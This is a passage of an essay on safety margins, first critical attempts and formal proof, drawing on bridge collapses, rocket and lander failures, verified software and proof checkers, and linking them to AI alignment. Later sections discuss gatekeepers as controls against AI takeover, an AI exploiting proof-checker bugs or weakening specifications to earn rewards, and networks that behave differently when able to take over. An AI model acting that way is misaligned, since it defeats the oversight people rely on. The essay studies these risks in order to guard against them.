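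Roebling made Haigh supply 150 extra wires for each cable free of charge. This added just under 3% to the planned 5,282 wires per cable and left the safety factor only slightly above five. Wire Rope News' *Brooklyn Bridge* quotes Roebling as calling the margin "perfectly safe, provided nothing further takes place". The trustees kept the fraud secret and went on buying from Haigh. The bridge opened in May 1883, and the bad wire is still in its cables.

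Roebling had suspected Haigh of dishonesty but had not calculated the effect of a fraud on this scale. He didn't need to, because he had allowed for weak wire, and bad wire weakens a cable the same way whether the cause is fraud or carelessness. It also helped that Haigh wanted money rather than a collapse, so he had no reason to put the worst wire where it would do the most damage.

The strength of the cables did not protect the men who dug the foundations. They worked at the bottom of the river in timber boxes filled with compressed air. Many fell ill with the bends, which doctors did not yet understand, and about five died. Roebling also became so ill that he directed the work from a distance for ten years. He had expected the bridge to take five years and cost $7 million, but it took 14 years and cost $15.5 million.

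### Quebec, Tacoma and London

The Quebec Bridge in Canada was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, with two steel arms extending over the St Lawrence River to hold up the middle. It collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers.

The lowest beams of each arm, called the lower chords, were under compression. A long column can buckle, or bow out sideways and give way, at a load well below what would crush the steel. For a perfectly straight column, the buckling load is π²EI/l², where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and l is the column's effective length. A column twice as long buckles under a quarter of the load. The chords at Quebec were harder to analyse because each consisted of several plates joined by lighter bars.

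The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the defective design of the lower chords. The designers had allowed higher stresses in the steel than in any past practice, without doing the experiments needed to check their judgement. They had also assumed too low a weight for the bridge and never corrected it. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which increased the weight by 18% according to ENR's *Construction History*. The commissioners thought the underestimate of the weight was serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been sound.

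There were warnings. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* reports that the steel began arriving heavier than expected in early 1906, and that the chord that failed first had been visibly bowed for days before the collapse.

Small errors in load and strength can together use up a margin quickly. In the worked example, a load 18% heavier and a strength 25% lower (the 25% is illustrative) raise the chance of failure from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A larger margin would probably have saved the Quebec Bridge, since thicker chords also resist buckling. The commissioners believed that engineers could still build a safe bridge of that span, but would need considerably more metal than if they understood steel columns better.

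Extra strength of the usual kind would have helped much less with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which fell on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* quotes the federal board of investigation, which found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind. But designers had treated wind as a steady push and had not considered how moving air affects a deck that is itself moving. In a wind of 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist by up to 45 degrees each way, 12 times a minute. Most of the main span fell into the water about an hour later.

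WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* gives torsional flutter as the usual explanation for the collapse, though engineers still disagree about the details. As the deck twists, it changes the airflow around it, and the air pushes the deck further in the direction it is already moving. Unlike simple resonance, this can happen in a steady wind, because the bridge's own motion sets the rhythm. If the air adds more energy in each swing than friction removes, the swings keep growing.

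Suppose each swing is 5% larger than the last. The swings then double every 14 cycles, which takes just over a minute at 12 cycles per minute. A deck strong enough to survive twice as much twisting would last only about a minute longer. A real deck doesn't follow such a simple rule, and this one lasted about an hour. It is more effective to stop the growth, for instance with a stiffer deck or one that lets the wind through. The original bridge had solid girders 8 feet deep. Its replacement has open trusses 33 feet deep and has stood since 1950.

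London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened in June 2000 and had to close three days later because it swayed so much. Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about failures, explains in American Scientist (2004) that the designers had left out the sideways force of walking. People push slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, at a rate that was close to the bridge's natural rate of sideways swing. When the deck started to move, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more. Later research suggests that people can add energy to the sway just by trying to stay upright, even if they don't fall into step.

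The bridge was strong enough to carry the crowd, but its factor of safety did not prevent the swaying. When the engineers later tested it with increasing numbers of walkers, it hardly moved until there were about 160, and then it swayed strongly. With 150 people, they would have found almost nothing wrong. In Paris, 150 people danced on the Passerelle Solferino as a test before it opened in 1999, and it still swayed alarmingly on its first day. The engineers in London fitted devices that absorb the motion, and the bridge reopened in February 2002.

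### Stretching a proven design

All three bridges extended a type that had worked before. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents, including a series of famous bridge failures. Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, quotes their finding that engineers had provided the strength that accepted methods required, and that the bridges had failed through "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". In each type, an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges grew as engineers made later ones longer or lighter, until it caused one to fail.

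If an engineer doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-sectional area that carries it increases only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles and a factor of safety of six falls to three. Galileo described large ships and obelisks that broke because their builders had copied the proportions of smaller ones (American Institute of Steel Construction [AISC], 2006). The effect of size on stress is easy to calculate, but flutter was not, and the Tacoma designers did not look for it. Their bridge was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and its deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot.

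Engineers had learned of the danger from wind in the nineteenth century, when it wrecked several suspension bridges. John Roebling studied those failures before designing his own bridges, and he added stiff trusses and diagonal cables to hold the deck still. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left them out. After the collapse in 1940, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering, published a history of such failures and remarked that the difficulties "were not new—they had simply been forgotten". Engineers had grown more confident with each success while losing the knowledge that their success depended on.

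*Failed Bridges* (2010), the Happy Pontist's review of Joachim Scheer's book of the same name, quotes Scheer as finding hardly any recent bridge failure that "more detailed calculation" could have prevented. People had either never considered what went wrong or been reckless.

Sibly and Walker's study began with failures, so it can't show how often it is safe to stretch a design. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest span in 1931, and it still stands. The Brooklyn Bridge was also a large step.

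Their other well-known observation, that a major bridge failure happens about every 30 years, is weaker still. They offered it only as "a point for discussion". In the 1990s Petroski used it to suggest that a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from its towers by straight cables, might fail around 2000. None did, and he then counted the swaying footbridges in London and Paris instead. The prediction is hard to test if such different events can confirm it.

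### How often first attempts fail

People who think AI can go well on a first critical try tend to cite Apollo or a famous bridge, while people who doubt it tend to cite disasters. Both groups choose their examples after seeing how things turned out. Survivorship bias also favors successes, because a standing bridge stays visible while few people remember the small rocket companies that went bankrupt. We can correct for these biases by counting every first attempt in a whole class.

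Eight young American companies made their first attempt to reach orbit between 2006 and 2025, and only Blue Origin succeeded. SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Astra, Firefly, ABL and Relativity all failed, though Rocket Lab's rocket was working well when safety officers ended the flight because of a fault in ground equipment. More experienced builders have done better. SpaceX's second rocket, the Falcon 9, reached orbit on its first flight in 2010, as did NASA's Space Launch System in 2022 and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan in 2024.

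Experience with one design doesn't always carry over to the next. Europe's Ariane 5 went off course and broke up less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from the reliable Ariane 4, but the new rocket picked up sideways speed faster, so a number in the software became too large for the space reserved for it. The error shut down the backup guidance unit and then the main one, because both ran the same software.

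Moon landings have a similar record, although engineers have known the physics and had working examples since the 1960s. The table covers landing missions from January 2019 to June 2025, except for a shoebox-sized Japanese craft that lost contact soon after launch. Russia counts as a newcomer because its previous landing was in 1976.

| | Landed upright | Landed but tipped over | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
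| First mission by an organization | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Later missions | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four upright landings in the second row were Chinese, and the fourth was India's second attempt. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lander in 2023. When the lander flew over the rim of a crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres. The software classified the jump in measured altitude as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. Its altitude estimate was near zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres up, so the lander hovered there until its fuel ran out, and fell. The company had moved the landing site after designing the software, and its simulations had not properly covered the new approach.

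Newcomers succeeded fully in one out of eight attempts in both groups. An observer who starts with no opinion would give the next newcomer a (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 20%, chance of success, by the same rule that gave 90% after eight successes in a row. With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be half or double that.

Large earth dams rarely fail at first use. Roughly 1% of them worldwide have failed, and about half of those failures came during the reservoir's first filling or within about five years of it. The risk per year was therefore several times higher early on than later. Engineers can usually fill a reservoir slowly and look for leaks as the water rises, much as Fermi's team added layers to their pile. At Teton Dam in Idaho, the main outlet was not ready in the spring of 1976, so the water rose faster than the engineers had planned. The dam burst in June and killed 11 people.

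These rates don't directly apply to a first critical try. A rocket company that can try again may launch early and learn from the failure, so its record is worse than it would be if it had only one chance. Organizations that take more care have done much better. By 2021, NASA had succeeded in nine of its ten attempts to land on Mars, even though nobody can repair a lander on its way down. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had 344 parts or steps that could each have ruined the mission, and it unfolded without a serious problem in the weeks after its launch in December 2021. Engineers had found torn fabric and loose fasteners during years of testing on the ground.

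So a newcomer attempting something like a Moon landing should expect to fail, while an experienced organization that tests thoroughly can succeed about 90% of the time. That is an excellent record for planetary science, but a 10% chance of failure would be alarming if a failure could never be corrected.

### Two space probes

Yudkowsky uses two NASA probes to argue that even excellent engineers can't remove the risk of an attempt that nobody can repair. The first, the $813 million Mars Observer, lost contact with Earth in August 1993, after 11 months of flight and three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. Investigators never learned the cause for certain, because the probe had switched off its transmitter, as planned, while it pressurized its fuel tanks. They thought it most likely that small amounts of propellant vapour had leaked past valves during the flight and collected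 in the pipes, and that when the tanks were pressurized, fuel and oxidizer met in a pipe and burst it.

NASA knew the relevant chemistry and physics, and had flown to Mars before. Yudkowsky concludes that this knowledge got the mission close to success but did not make a new probe a repetition of old ones. The investigators criticized the builders for relying heavily on designs for satellites in Earth orbit, which usually pressurize their tanks within days of launch. A tiny leak that is harmless over a few days can matter over 11 months. Sibly and Walker found the same pattern in bridges, where engineers extended proven designs to longer spans. The failure is therefore evidence about the risk of extending a proven design without rechecking what it depends on, and not only about the risk of novelty in general.

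The second is Viking 1, the lander whose battery update overwrote its antenna software. People could fix mistakes in the lander, which they could not do with Mars Observer's pipes. It landed on Mars in July 1976 for a planned mission of 90 days and worked for more than six years. The last update was meant to make its worn battery stop discharging at a minimum voltage instead of after a fixed time. Afterwards, engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing and contact the lander, but they failed.

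Viking 1 is an odd example of failure, since it lasted about 25 times as long as planned. An ordinary check, such as testing the update on a copy of the lander's computer, might have caught the mistake. But Yudkowsky's point doesn't depend on the mistake being subtle. When a system can be repaired, most mistakes are no longer dangerous. The remaining danger comes from the few that disable the means of repair, so they deserve far more caution than the rest.

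Such a channel can still be very useful. In 2024, NASA engineers restored the Voyager 1 probe, launched in 1977, after a memory chip failed about 24 billion kilometres from Earth. They moved the lost code to other parts of the memory piece by piece, which was possible only because the probe could still receive commands.

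## What would a formal proof add?

A formal proof can remove almost all mistakes from a deduction, but not from the model or the specification that the deduction relies on. How much a proof would add to a first critical try therefore depends on where the mistakes are likely to be.

### The parts of a proof of safety

A proof of safety needs a model of the world, a specification and a deduction that connects them. Suppose engineers want to prove that a self-driving car will not hit a wall. In their model, the car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Their specification is that the car stops before the wall. They deduce that it covers 10 metres before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking, so it must start to react more than 35 metres from the wall.

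An engineer who forgets the reaction time will calculate a stopping distance of 25 metres, and the car will hit the wall at about 13 metres per second. A program that checks proofs would catch this mistake. But on ice the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. A car that starts to react 35 metres away then hits the wall at about 17 metres per second, even though every step of the deduction is valid. The specification can fail too, because a car that stops in time but on a railway crossing still meets it.

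The chance that the model, the specification or the deduction is wrong is at most the sum of the chances for each. If the model and the specification each have a 5% chance of being wrong and the deduction has a 20% chance, a perfect deduction lowers this upper limit from 30% to 10%. If the deduction has only a 1% chance of being wrong to begin with, perfecting it lowers the limit from 11% to 10%.

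### Verified software

Programmers have the most experience with proofs about working systems. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small kernel, behave as the specification requires. A kernel is the core of an operating system and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Testing and ordinary use had turned up 16 faults in that code, and the work on the proof turned up another 144. The proof and its tools took about 20 person-years, roughly nine times the effort of designing and writing the kernel.

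Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 held up when teams later spent a long time trying to break into real systems that used it, including a piloted helicopter.

CompCert, a verified compiler, offers a cleaner comparison. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had fed random programs to a range of compilers and found more than 325 bugs. They found a few early faults in CompCert, in parts that the proof did not cover. They then tested a newer version for about six years of computer time and found no wrong translations. Every other compiler they tested had faults in the middle stages of translation, which in CompCert are covered by the proof.

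These results show that a proof can remove faults that testing misses, but each proof relies on assumptions and covers only some properties. The seL4 team assumed that the processor works as its manual describes, and their proofs don't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, unverified code packed requests wrongly, which let a client put several commands into a single request. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols.

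The proof had therefore confined the bugs to a small, known area that people could search. The group wrote a testing tool for that area which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in the same year, exploited a gap in a model. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. Other researchers had proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret. But an attacker could make the access point resend the third message, and many devices responded by reinstalling the same key and restarting their packet counter.

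The device combines the key and the counter to make a string of random-looking bits, k, which it mixes with each message. If two messages m₁ and m₂ use the same k, an eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted versions gets

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. The secret bits cancel, so anyone who can guess part of one message can read the same part of the other. The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem of 2005 is still true. Its authors had not modelled the moment at which a device installs the key.

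### Who asked for proof?

MIRI's published statements only partly support its reputation for demanding proof. In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, listed what proofs can't do. His examples came mostly from cryptography, where researchers often describe ciphers as "provably secure".

Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that anyone who can break his cipher can also find the secret prime factors of a large public number n. The sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the owner into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. If n is 77, for example, the attacker can square 10 to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23, and ask the owner to decrypt 23. The owner may answer 32, because 32² = 1,024 also leaves 23. The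 difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so the attacker has found a secret factor. Rabin's proof was sound, but his definition of security left out attackers who could get numbers decrypted.

Formal proofs can also be wrong. Muehlhauser described a digital signature scheme from 2007 that came with a four-page proof of security. In 2009 other researchers broke the scheme easily, and the proof turned out to contain an error that nobody had noticed.

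Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be certain that an AI was "provably friendly", because both the specification and the proof would be open to doubt. But he also wrote that an AI proved correct might work, while one without a proof "definitely won't work". In a footnote he allowed that the proof might cover only the system's top layer of control. He gave no argument for "definitely", and engineers have made many dangerous things work without a proof.

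The same page quotes a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky said he valued proofs because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He did not think proofs gave certainty, since the axioms might contradict one another. Informal arguments become less reliable as they get longer, because small chances of a mistake at each step add up, as in the 30-step argument about cosmic rays.

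Yudkowsky expected an AI to rewrite its own code many times, so even a tiny chance of corrupting its goals with each rewrite would add up. An AI that proved each rewrite correct could avoid this accumulated risk. In 2008 he said that provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modification was the only way he could see to create a friendly AI.

His 2026 remark that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle is consistent with most of these earlier views. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that proof would not be sufficient, and Yudkowsky's early proposals concerned an AI's internal structure rather than its effects on the world. But both men had also written that some kind of proof was necessary. Critics who remember MIRI as demanding proofs are therefore partly right, though wrong if they think MIRI expected proof to be sufficient.

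### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) went further in *Provably safe systems*, calling proof the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed requirements. An AI could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker, and people would stay in charge of the requirements. Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check, and one existing checker is only 300 lines long. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they didn't trust.

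They don't expect the programs that pass to be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. They hope other AI systems will work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

The lack of a known safety proof is weak evidence that a system has a flaw. Some argue that only formal proof is enough, using Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every possible case has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, they reason, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. But a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

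The next year, a broader group that included both of them proposed a more flexible version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, but the verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The group accepts that any guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day and ε at one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 69% after a year.

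"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models by how much safety each would give. Near the bottom is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, and near the top is a model formally derived from the laws of physics. People are the hardest thing to model. The paper suggests listing every way a person might behave and checking that the AI is safe in each case. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but a longer list makes the specification harder to meet. If the model lets people do anything at all, no AI can guarantee that nobody gets hurt.

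Specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. Engineers can already write one for a drone that must stay inside a set region. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, they would need a definition of harm and a model detailed enough to predict what happens to people who take the advice. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. As in the research that MIRI called deconfusion, researchers have to clarify concepts such as harm and belief before they can state a theorem to prove.

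### The objection from the real world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a proof of this kind about any machine's effects in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis roughly 20% of the risk comes from software. Perfect software would therefore lower the chance of failure only from about 50% to about 40%.

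Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before making anything. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was about the best anyone could do. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of a real one, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Dickson adds that even with a valid proof, a buyer would still have to check whether the machine they received is the one the proof describes.

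Omohundro answered a similar criticism in early 2025. He wrote that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. He said he had never proposed that a computer should work out which DNA is safe. More generally, he wants "gatekeepers" between an AI and the equipment it uses. The AI can reason in any way, but the gatekeeper carries out an action only if it comes with a valid proof that the action meets the specification.

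This is a good answer to the objection about simulating bodies, because checking a list requires no biology. But it replaces the property people care about, that the machine never makes anything dangerous, with an easier one. The board still has to get the list right, and an AI that wants to cause harm may not need a DNA machine. Gatekeepers protect against a takeover only if someone has identified every route that needs one.

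Dalrymple and colleagues also address the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They reply that any argument for safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and it is probably the best reason to attempt such models even when no proof is expected soon. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI trying to take over needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan.

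*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate in the conditions where AI operates, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. People are a much bigger problem for their approach than physics is.

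Bridges are one example of what theory can achieve. About 25% of those built in the 1870s reportedly collapsed within a decade, and better theory is credited with later cutting the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers made that improvement without formal proofs that their bridges were safe. They used a better understanding of structures, along with tests and safety margins, so the example supports conceptual understanding at least as much as it supports proof.

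### ARIA changes course

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its original plan in early 2024 was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

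In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA decided to spend more on tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple suggested that a first demonstration could be a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

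Nora Ammann, who was directing the programme by May 2026, said ARIA had moved £18 million into the tools. Ammann also gave a political reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Neither reason implies that proofs about AI are impossible. ARIA moved towards them in one sense, since it now expects AI to greatly reduce the work of verification. But it also shifted its focus from controlling powerful AI to protecting computer systems, where specifications are much easier to write. A verified firewall could make a takeover harder, though the proof would not show whether an AI would attempt one.

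### When proofs become cheap

Machines now write proofs that would once have taken experts years. Many are in Lean, a language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) attributes Lean's appeal to the fact that no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal model at Anthropic finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026.

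AI can do the same for software. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, and proved the new version correct for every possible input. The main requirement for such a program is easy to state, which is that unpacking a compressed file must give back the original. But a program that just copied the file would also meet that requirement.

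In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day, a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts without Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

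All three withdrawn manuscripts were among the roughly 400 without Lean code, a withdrawal rate of just under 1% for that group, and later readers may find more errors. This doesn't prove Lean's value, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of falling in that group anyway. A better reason to trust checked proofs is that a checker rejects a wrong sign wherever it matters to the proof.

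Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Kumar made it with AI assistance and that it relied on a bug in the kernel, the small central program that checks every Lean proof. The developers issued a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. According to the release note from Lean (2026), a separate checker did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

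This qualifies what Yudkowsky wrote in 2005. The steps of a machine-checked proof don't each add their own risk, but they all depend on the same checker. That is still a great improvement, because people can examine one small program very thoroughly. A checked proof is less reassuring if its author is looking for bugs in the checker to exploit.

Mistakes in the specification are harder to eliminate. Xena gives the example of someone who states Fermat's Last Theorem for all whole numbers a, b and c, forgetting that Lean counts zero among them. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as well-formed. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to solve a problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a less general result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the full result, but a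 reader who saw only that the code passed might assume it did.

Even stating a theorem formally can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed just to state it take about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked some of the hardest ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

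That kind of evidence only reveals specifications that demand too much, as in the example with zero, because nobody will be able to prove them and someone will notice. When a specification demands too little, as a safety specification does if it leaves out a kind of harm, the proof gets easier and everything appears to be fine. An AI rewarded for finished proofs might also learn to weaken the specification if it were allowed to write it.

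Mathematicians agree on what their theorems mean before they write them in code, but there isn't yet an agreed informal statement of "this AI will not harm people" to translate. Even in mathematics, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a hasty effort to formalize everything could do lasting damage, though they are impressed by AI's ability to prove theorems. Ammann similarly expects that as software verification becomes routine, trust will depend mostly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with care.

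Proofs that are quick to produce therefore lower the risk from bad deductions almost to zero but don't directly reduce the other risks. They could help indirectly, because engineers who can get a proof in an hour can try many specifications and see what each one permits. They also make it practical to verify far more of the ordinary software that an AI would have to break into.

### Heuristic arguments

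The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has looked for something between a proof and an informal argument. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed studying "heuristic arguments", which would be as precise as proofs but could be overturned by further arguments. They started from the observation that people usually estimate the chance of two things happening together by multiplying the separate chances, unless they know of a connection between them.

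Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, show how this works. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If the two numbers in a pair were independent, the chance that both are prime would be 1/(ln n)², which adds up to about 6,250 pairs below one million. But the two numbers are either both odd or both even, so they are both odd half the time, not a quarter of the time as they would be if they were independent. The estimate should therefore double. Similar corrections apply to divisibility by 3, 5 and each larger prime.

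| Connections taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Both numbers are odd or both are even | 12,490 |
| Also divisibility by 3 | 9,370 |
| Also divisibility by 5 | 8,780 |
| Also divisibility by all larger primes | 8,250 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the true value, without any proof about how twin primes are distributed. But the first correction made the estimate worse, and someone who stopped there would have been wrong by half. If the conclusion had been proved, no new argument could overturn it.

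ARC hopes to apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks. Suppose an AI does something catastrophic on one input in ten billion. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30 billion trials without a failure to rule out a rate that high. With a heuristic argument, researchers would instead use the network's internal numbers and how they combine to estimate how often the catastrophic output occurs, even if nobody could find an input that causes it.

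In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried a simple version on small language models. They picked outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and compared ways of estimating those rates from about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of the outputs even once. One method searched for inputs that made the output more likely and then corrected for the search. Another extrapolated from the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs to rarer ones. Both did better than plain sampling, but the search did best, which is a little disappointing for ARC because the extrapolation is closer to what it needs for cases where a search finds nothing.

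Progress on explaining whole networks has been slow. In January 2026 ARC released a collection of tiny networks it had trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters without succeeding, and leading AI models have many billions.

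Even a complete theory of heuristic arguments would need a precise description of the catastrophic output and of the inputs the AI will meet, so the problems of specification and modelling would remain. The theory would relax only the demand for a watertight deduction. This matters most for neural networks, because their behaviour may have no short proof. The estimated probability of catastrophe would also depend on whether people had found all the important connections. If a network had learned to behave differently when it could take over, the connection they missed might be the one that made catastrophe likely.

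## Why does a margin protect less against an adversary?

Spare strength keeps a bridge safe partly because the conditions it doesn't cover are rare. Someone who wants the bridge to fall can look for its weakest point and make those conditions likely. An adversary makes confidence harder to get but doesn't rule it out. For example, banks protect payments with ciphers that nobody has proved secure, even though thieves and governments keep trying to break them.

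### Loads that someone chooses

Suppose 10,000 rare conditions would each make a system fail, and each arises by chance once in a billion uses. Together they cause one failure in 100,000 uses, which may be acceptable. But someone who can find one of these conditions and create it on purpose can make the system fail almost every time.

Removing faults helps less against an adversary than against bad luck. The table assumes that an adversary has a 1% chance of finding any particular condition, independently of the others.

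| Conditions left | Failures by chance | Chance that the searcher finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 uses | almost 100% |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million uses | 63% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million uses | 10% |
| 1 | 1 in a billion uses | 1% |

Removing 99% of the conditions that cause failure makes accidents a hundred times rarer, but an adversary searching for the rest still has better than even odds of finding one. By the rule of three, 300,000 ordinary uses without a failure support an upper limit of one in 100,000 on the rate of accidental failure, but they set no limit on how often an adversary can cause one.

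Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a philanthropist and a computer security expert. A program that takes in one kilobyte at a time has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs per second, it would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one of them, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program may find a bad input anyway. The expert adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the selection for unusual inputs.

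In 1995 the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham described the contrast in terms of two imaginary computers. Most programmers deal with Murphy's computer, where anything that can go wrong eventually does. Designers of security protocols program Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Needham had published such a protocol himself, with Michael Schroeder in 1978. It let two computers confirm each other's identity and had three short messages at its core. Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest participant could use it to impersonate someone else.

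A margin can still protect against an opponent if the load they can apply has a known limit. The steel rod in the load–strength model had an average strength of 200, with a standard deviation of 20, and broke about 3 times in 100,000 under random loads. An opponent who can apply at most 150 will apply 150 every time and break about one rod in 160. An opponent who can apply 250 will break more than 99% of rods. If the opponent can saw through the rod instead of pulling on it, the rod's strength under load hardly matters.

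### Fewer assumptions

Soares compares alignment to computer security because both need systems that survive intelligent searches for loopholes. He imagines a program with a dozen flaws, none of them serious in ordinary use. If ordinary use triggered each flaw once in a thousand uses, independently of the others, it would trigger all twelve together once in 10³⁶ uses. An attacker who knows about the flaws can trigger all twelve in a row.

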